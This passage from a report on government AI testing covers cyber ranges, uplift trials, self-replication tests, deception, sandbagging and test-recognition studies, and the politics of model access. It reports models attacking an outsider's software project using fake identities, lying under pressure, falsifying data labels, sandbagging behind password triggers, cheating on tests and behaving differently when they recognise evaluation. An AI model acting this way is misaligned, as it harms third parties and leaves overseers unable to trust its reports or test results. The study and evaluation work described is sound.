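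To measure uplift, which none of these results does, AISI had non-experts write protocols for a virology procedure, some with advanced models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

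odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds ratio of 4.7 is good evidence that the models helped, but it doesn't show how many more people could do the task, because that also depends on the internet group's success rate. Suppose 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure). Their odds would be 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18 for the group with the models, which is a success rate of 54%, with a confidence interval of 41% to 66%. The uplift would be 34 percentage points. If only 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would give a success rate of 20% for the other group and an uplift of 15 points.

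A person with a feasible protocol still has to carry it out. AISI reports that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The first finding includes no comparison with novices who lacked a model. The second is weak evidence that the model caused the success, since careful or determined people may both ask more questions and do better work.

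Trials of this kind are expensive mainly because they need so many people. In the hypothetical trial from the first section, 20 of 100 novices succeeded with a search engine and 35 of 100 with a model. The measured uplift was 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 points to 27. A government might ignore an uplift of 3 points but be alarmed by one of 27. Halving the width of that interval would require four times as many people, or 800. Laboratory trials also cost more per person than written ones, because each participant needs a bench, materials and supervision, possibly for days, rather than a computer and an afternoon.

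The trials are also hard to design. According to UK AISI, testers must decide how much expertise participants should have, how long they get, and how to reward effort and check attention. They must also find a harmless task that is close enough to the dangerous one to be informative. The institute concluded that human trials can't cover every danger. It uses them to learn what level of skill in a model should cause concern, then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests.

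### Breaking into a simulated network

Hacking is easier to test than biology because the whole test can run on a computer. AISI's simpler tests are short puzzles, which experts sort by the experience a person would need to solve them. The institute uses 70 of these to compare models over time: 18 for people with technical skills but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for experts with more than ten. In late 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice puzzles. By late 2025, the best models solved half, and AISI had tested the first model that could solve any of the expert puzzles. Because the set has only eight expert puzzles, solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

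A puzzle usually has one flaw to find on one machine. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, describes such puzzles as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use. A cyber range is meant to be closer to a real attack. It is a simulated network, with several kinds of computer connected as they might be in a company. The model has to get from a first foothold to a valuable target. It must keep track of what it has learned, recover from dead ends and combine small gains, any of which may be too hard for a model that does well on puzzles.

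The institute's cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, poorly defended company with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Because the designers know the steps, they can give partial credit to a model that gets stuck partway. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack.

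Eight months later, two OpenAI models beat a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the main difference is that the designers of Zero Energy, unlike those of The Last Ones, did not leave a way in for the model to find. The new range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

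Each model started on a computer connected to a research network but had no login for the network. It was told only its goal, which was to take control of the network's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password in the scrambled form in which Windows stores it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

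A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in 20, so twelve straight successes don't prove that the model always succeeds. But the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too wide to be explained by luck. These models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools.

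Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. The institute did this to keep refusals from hiding the models' skill. The range's security software could act automatically, but there was no team to investigate alerts. In a company with such a team, 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. Zorz adds that one Windows protection for stored login secrets was off for technical reasons, and that the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

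A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. This weakens the result as evidence that they could get into such a company from scratch. But the range was still hard with the error in it, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and made no progress.

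AISI thinks the results support the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy matches that description quite closely, but it is a single, unusual target. Most real organisations rely on cloud services, have years of forgotten equipment and employ people who fall for phishing. Some of those differences would help an attacker and others would hinder one. The institute also didn't measure how much the models could help a human hacker, so there is no uplift figure to compare with the one for biology.

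### How far open-weight models lag

Testing a closed model with its safeguards off matters even though its customers never get that version, because open-weight models usually catch up, and anybody can remove their safeguards. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare.

The institute measures the delay by finding the earlier closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released that June. It was four to seven months behind, matching a closed model from February 2026 on the short puzzles and one from November 2025 on the ranges. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI points out that the method measures only how long open-weight developers took to match older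 models, and that the closed models released in April 2026 had improved much more sharply than those.

Another open-weight model soon provided a test of the estimate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the range, and it finished the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven.

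Kimi K3's average progress was well short of the best closed models', but it first completed the range only three months after any model had. It succeeded in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. However, The Last Ones doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alarms, whereas in a real network the first failed attempt might lead the defenders to close the security gap.

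A second test, ExploitBench, showed the difference more clearly. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI, the American institute, has published mostly broad comparisons between Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. It later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. That test used the hacking challenges in Cybench, which anybody can also run from Inspect's registry.

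In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and combined them into one score, with a method designed for school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that took different sets of tests. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

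On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with a model released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that were not public, so its estimate is probably more reliable. But the single score combines very different results. DeepSeek's model got 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 32% on CAISI's set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 got 71%. The hacking comparison is the useful one for a government worried about cyberattacks, and hacking is the only dangerous capability that any of the five domains tests directly.

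In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that Kimi K3's release had cast doubt on the estimated eight-month lead. The joint British and American assessment, published six days later, showed that the best American models were still clearly ahead, at least in hacking.

### Long tasks and copying itself

AISI measures autonomy partly by the length of software tasks that a model can finish without help, measured in the time an expert would need. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%, according to AISI. Experts estimated the task lengths, and the tasks have clear instructions and a clear end, which many real jobs lack.

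AISI's RepliBench tests whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. It breaks the problem into parts: getting the model's own files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying time on a cloud provider's computers. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of 11 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

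That average makes self-copying look closer than it was. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. For example, a model that succeeded 90% of the time at each of the first two stages, 40% at the third and 20% at the fourth would average 60%, but it would complete all four in a row only about 6% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.065). It would also have to avoid detection throughout. AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and at the end of 2025 the institute had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

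The RepliBench figures are more than a year old. Zero Energy provides more recent evidence about autonomy, although AISI built it to test hacking. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, and no human helped it plan or get past an obstacle. A model that can pursue one goal for that long while repairing its own tools has some of the abilities that the later stages of RepliBench require, but only a new RepliBench run could show how many.

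### Changing people's minds

Like uplift trials, persuasion tests need human participants, but as the model's targets rather than its users. In large studies, AISI recorded people's views on political issues before and after a conversation with a model, and compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion mattered more than size, and with it small open-weight models could rival large commercial ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The studies recorded stated views, which are weaker evidence of influence than changes in behaviour.

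A model that can persuade won't necessarily mislead people in ordinary use. Around the 2024 British general election, AISI compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot with people who used a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The chatbots were answering questions, without instructions to persuade. Persuasion also differs from deception, because a model can change somebody's mind with true statements.

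### What the tests cost

Once a test exists, running it can be surprisingly cheap. These are the prices of single attempts on AISI's two ranges, from AISI and Zorz:

| Model | Range | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | about $1 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | about $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | The Last Ones | about $85 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median) |
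| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 (median) |

At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would cost about $2,000, which most companies that sell an AI product could afford. AISI completed the runs in four days in November.

Few companies could afford to build the range. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If five specialists had worked on it full time at $10,000 a month each (invented figures), their pay would have been $250,000, more than a hundred times the cost of the runs. This is a reason to share ranges, because the second user pays only for the runs. A government could save each company those five months by putting a finished range into a toolkit, if it were willing to publish it.

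Getting a model's best performance takes further work that is harder to share. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and surrounding software for a single model. Its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach one level of performance, the improved setup needed only about an eighth of the tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) that the older one used. A company that ran the same tasks with a toolkit's default settings would have got the lower score, with no sign that a higher one was possible. AISI says its own tests probably underestimate models in general too, because it often can't train them further and doesn't always build special software for each one.

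The default settings can still be good enough for ranking models. CAISI used the standard agent that comes with Inspect for its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and gave every model the same software and budget. This makes the comparison fair, but it is a less reliable way to find out the most that any one model could do.

Interpreting a result also takes expertise. Someone had to notice the router error in Zero Energy and work out what it had allowed the models to do. A company that saw only the score might conclude from "12 out of 12" that its own network was defenceless, or from "0 out of 12" that the model was harmless, when a better setup could have changed the outcome. Biology results are even harder to interpret, because a score of 61% doesn't show how many more people could do harm.

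Once every new model solves a test range, the range is saturated and its builders have to start again. In December 2025 AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic attacks in several stages. On one of its ranges they could increasingly find the first of nine flags but seldom the second or third. The Last Ones was solved four months later. Constantin reports that when AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, announced the Zero Energy results, he wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models had solved it the first time the institute tested them on it.

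The institute's forecasts have become outdated just as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released after that exceeded both trends. The February figure was for tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a fixed token limit, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If models can handle one-hour tasks today, in a year they would handle tasks of nearly three hours at the slower rate and nearly six at the faster one. A toolkit updated annually would need hacking tasks several times longer in each edition, and its makers would have to start building them before they knew how good the models would be.

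## Testing for deception and the limits of any test

A hacking test may go out of date within months, but until then its result is clear, because the model either recovers the password or doesn't. The result of a deception test is harder to interpret, because telling a lie from a mistake takes evidence of what the model believed.

Deception is also partly a propensity. Most capable language models can write a convincing falsehood, so it is more useful to test when they will do so, which varies with the situation. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users. A model could also hold back on an exam about hazardous biology, but if it answers correctly, it has the knowledge, even if it recognises the test.

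### Honesty under pressure

MASK, the honesty test in Inspect's registry, has the simplest design: it checks whether a model's answers change when the model has a reason to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, which avoids the question of whether models really believe things. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief and don't score it as lying.

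Each test case pressures the model to lie by giving it a task, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from a falsehood. Across 1,500 cases, lie rates in the main list of ten models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Evasive answers count as neither lies nor honest statements, so a model with a low lie rate isn't necessarily honest. None of the leading models charted was honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to be less honest (a rank correlation of about −0.6). All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

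MASK's automated grading matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases, so the 1.4-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B means very little. A more basic problem is that in some cases the model deceives an outside audience on its user's behalf. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request may still be truthful with the company that runs it. MASK also counts only false statements, so a model can leave out a crucial fact without being marked as lying.

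### Staged conflicts

Staged tests more directly address the fear that a model will deceive or defy the people in charge of it. The tester gives the model a job, makes the permitted route very hard, and leaves a forbidden one open. AISI built such a test after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project during a hacking test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model has a hacking challenge with a defined target, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet seems accessible. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to slip malicious code into an outsider's project, which often involved fake identities and misleading explanations. Other models simulated the tools and the internet, so no real person was at risk.

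| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These rates depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the model on the ten scenarios that had most often provoked it, and it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When they added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49. A toolkit has to use a particular wording, so a company whose instructions are stricter or looser would learn little about its own product's rate.

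Two staged tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Souly and colleagues' runs, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code 29% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company planted an extra, forbidden target in the infrastructure around some extremely hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both tests measure whether a model that is failing at its task will go outside it, and both ran without cyber safeguards. If a toolkit included only one of them, the choice of test would determine which model looked much safer to its users.

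The investigation of Mythos 5 also shows how hard it is to establish what a model believes. During the incident, the model had described its target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When they questioned the model separately, it then usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it resume the task, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. By MASK's definition, the model's belief is the answer it gives to the neutral question, but here that answer poorly predicted what it did. A toolkit that only asked models what they would do might well have passed this model.

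### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging tests check whether a model is hiding what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams of researchers against each other. The first team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys. The second team had to identify the two sandbagging models. After 160 hours of work on transcripts, prompts and the models' internal signals, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would typically have got two or three.

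However, training on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Testers may therefore be able to remove underperformance that they can't detect. But a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved the decoys. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-based underperformance may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. Their tests had clear right answers, which staged scenarios about honesty usually lack. A company that rents a model may not be able to train it, and few companies would spend 240 hours on the question.

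### How often models notice a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

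How often models mention unprompted that they may be in a test varies much more than their ability to recognise tests when asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The rates for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) called the rate in its own tests "extremely low".

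The tests themselves probably explain much of the difference. When AISI's researchers ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulation, most models did no better than chance at distinguishing the results from the institute's real coding sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to spot because they were sensitive and high-stakes, which the models noted. Better simulation can't remove that clue, because a chance to do serious harm unobserved is unusual in ordinary work.

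A model may detect a test even if its output never mentions one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for six open-weight models, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using only the models' internal signals. However, the classifier may be detecting differences that the models don't use.

It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' statements that they are being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering the relevant internal signals changed how models responded to harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found such statements had little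 effect. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

This bias can also make a measured rate too high or too low. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it sometimes gave the simulation as a reason for attacking, so its 32% rate may be too high. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models' low rates reflect better conduct or better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, so its 60% rate, the worst in the table, is probably one of the more trustworthy.

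### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Some of these problems arise even without deception. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. A failed break-in is always inconclusive, because no method can show that testers have drawn out everything the model can do. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a hacking benchmark. When another team put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% in a single attempt, about 14 times the first result, and 100% with several attempts.

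They allow a partial exception for misuse. If testers are better than any attacker at getting results from a model, and still can't make it do harm, attackers presumably can't either. Testers lose that advantage with open-weight models, since an attacker has everything the testers have. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities the testers never found. They also say that staged temptations can reveal misconduct but can't provide robust evidence of good conduct.

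Later work has qualified the argument that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. The single worked example in Taylor and colleagues' experiment shows that testers can sometimes recover hidden performance, but only on tasks to which they already have an answer, a limit that Barnett and Thiergart had pointed out. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found that models in its hacking tests tried to get answers by illegitimate means, which can make them look more able than they are. A success therefore sets a lower bound only after somebody has checked how the model achieved it. Although failures can't rule out a skill, a hundred failures by a well-equipped model make it less likely that the model has it.

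Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the lower bound into a mathematical model. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Each level u has a test sensitivity r(u), which is higher where testing is more thorough. If a model has reached level y, the chance that the tests completely miss its crossing of a danger threshold y* is:

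P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the model has reached 10. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of a miss is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If there are fewer tests above level 6, and sensitivity there drops to 0.1, the chance is e^(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 41%. These results match the paper's illustrations, which give just under 10% and 40%. When the threshold is in the range with few tests, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits a toolkit with many tests for everyday faults and few for severe ones.

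The model assumes that tests never raise a false alarm, and cheating breaks that assumption. Bova and colleagues foresaw that deliberate underperformance would lower sensitivity at the dangerous end of the scale. This could get much worse if an AI system can recognize tests, because every test can then be affected at once. If the system held back on all tests above the threshold, sensitivity there would be zero and the chance of a miss would be 100%, however many tests the toolkit contained.

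### What 300 clean runs show

Even a model that never recognises a test can pass by luck. If it deceives in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deception in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent shows no deception in 300 test runs, its true rate of deception could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 requests a month could deceive somebody 1,000 times a month, assuming the test runs resembled its ordinary work.

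A small test can miss rare deception. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A company that ran the same task 300 times would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsified labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Apollo saw no falsified labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.015%.

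Repeating a scenario doesn't always add an independent run. Souly and colleagues ran each of their scenarios five times. For 100 scenarios that makes 500 runs, and a clean result would give a bound of 0.6%. If the repeats of each scenario nearly always gave the same result, the evidence would be closer to that from 100 runs, and the bound would be closer to 3%.

The bound fails altogether if the model acts differently in tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise a share q of them. Only those unrecognised runs say anything about real use, so the bound becomes:

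p ≤ 3 / (q × n)

With 300 clean runs, the bound is 2% if the model fails to recognise half the tests and 10% if it fails to recognise one in ten. If it fails to recognise only one in a hundred, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. Testers don't know how many tests a model fails to recognise, and counting the runs in which it mentions a test gives only a rough idea. Apollo concluded that, because GPT-6 Astra so often said it recognised a test and testing lasted only three days, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

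### What a pass would mean

Suppose the airline from the first section runs 300 staged scenarios from a public toolkit on its customer service agent and finds no deception. This shows only that the agent doesn't readily deceive in those scenarios, with those instructions and tools, and even that assumes it didn't recognise them as tests. The agent might still be able to deceive if it tried, or might do so under a kind of pressure that no scenario covers. Publishing the scenarios weakens the result further, because models may have learned them. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of MASK's 1,500 cases private to check for this, but a toolkit that anyone can download can have private cases only if somebody else runs them.

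An imperfect test can still catch clear failures. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's task. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 99% chance of exposing the problem and would have cost very little. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 said about a real person.

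The reply supports putting deception tests in toolkits but gives little reason to set a pass mark for them. Failures also need checking, because in the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, every flagged run that the researchers reviewed by hand was a false alarm by the automated grader. A company using such a test would need someone to read the transcripts. It could then report the failures it had confirmed, the number of runs, and how often the model mentioned being tested. Li and colleagues' software works with any test built for Inspect, so the company could also report how easily models recognise the test.

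## Obstacles institutes have met: access, law, secrecy, money and unsafe tests

Before anyone can report how often a model lies or how well it hacks, the developer has to provide the model, somebody has to pay for the work, and the test must not harm outsiders. Institutes have had trouble with all three, mostly in 2026. These problems came too late to explain what Singapore left out of AI Verify and Moonshot, but they affect whether any government could add such tests to a toolkit now.

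### The access dispute

AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. In an early progress report, AISI wrote that companies at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 had accepted that governments should test their models before release. British law did not require the companies to keep that promise.

The US government began to take more interest in testing in the spring of 2026. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported testing agreements with three more developers and updated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before releasing it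 more widely.

Politico first reported on 24 September that the same office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI, the British institute, until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

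Anthropic had already kept back one model, Mythos 5.1, offering it only to American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

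There is less evidence for the reversal. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites the Telegraph's report and adds that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded. AISI's later work supports the Telegraph's account. Its investigation of Mythos 5, published in October, included results for Mythos 5.1. At the start of December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These results show that AISI got the models, but not whether it got them before release.

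Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and officials may have made and withdrawn the request on other dates. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer because Anthropic had withheld that model before the Politico report.

The case shows that a request from Washington was probably enough to make at least one American company withhold a model, and that Britain had no power to overrule it. It doesn't show that the White House wanted to end British testing. The official quoted by Politico described a queue with the US at the front. Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight, since British officials were reportedly preparing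 to call for international regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded only that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, which is the safest of these readings because it requires only that access stopped once.

AISI could still have too little time if it must wait for the American review to finish. If a developer handed over a model 30 days before release and the American review took 20 days (an invented figure), AISI would have ten days left. Its automated tests alone can take two weeks, so it would have no time for expert red-teaming or human trials before release.

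### Who must test and who may inspect

A law could give an institute access that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. Britain and the US have no such national law, while the EU and South Korea have passed laws that place duties on developers.

| | Who must test or assess models | Who may inspect | What is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nobody | AISI, if the developer agrees | No law on testing advanced models |
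| United States (federal) | Nobody | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Voluntary framework, completed August 2026 |
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| South Korea | Developers of systems above a computing threshold | The science ministry | Law since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

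The American framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that developers may share a model with the government 30 days before a wider release, and that the arrangement must not become a licensing regime. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the framework by their August deadline. The framework's tests cover hacking, so a developer could take part without anyone checking whether its model deceives people or helps with biological weapons.

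The framework also leaves out open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) credits this to Axios, and GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes it to people familiar with a private meeting between officials and AI companies. The omission matters less after a model is released, because CAISI can then download it without asking anybody. But by then it is too late to prevent the release or recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

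The American arrangements may not be voluntary in practice. OpenAI's executives said in June that the promised process did not exist yet, although officials were already asking the company to stagger a launch. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that wants government contracts and export permission has good reasons to agree to what officials ask. Reuters reported that Trump's AI task force also told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents involving their models. A developer can meet that requirement without running any particular test.

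The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the others. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a sense of scale, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would reach the threshold in about 29 days:

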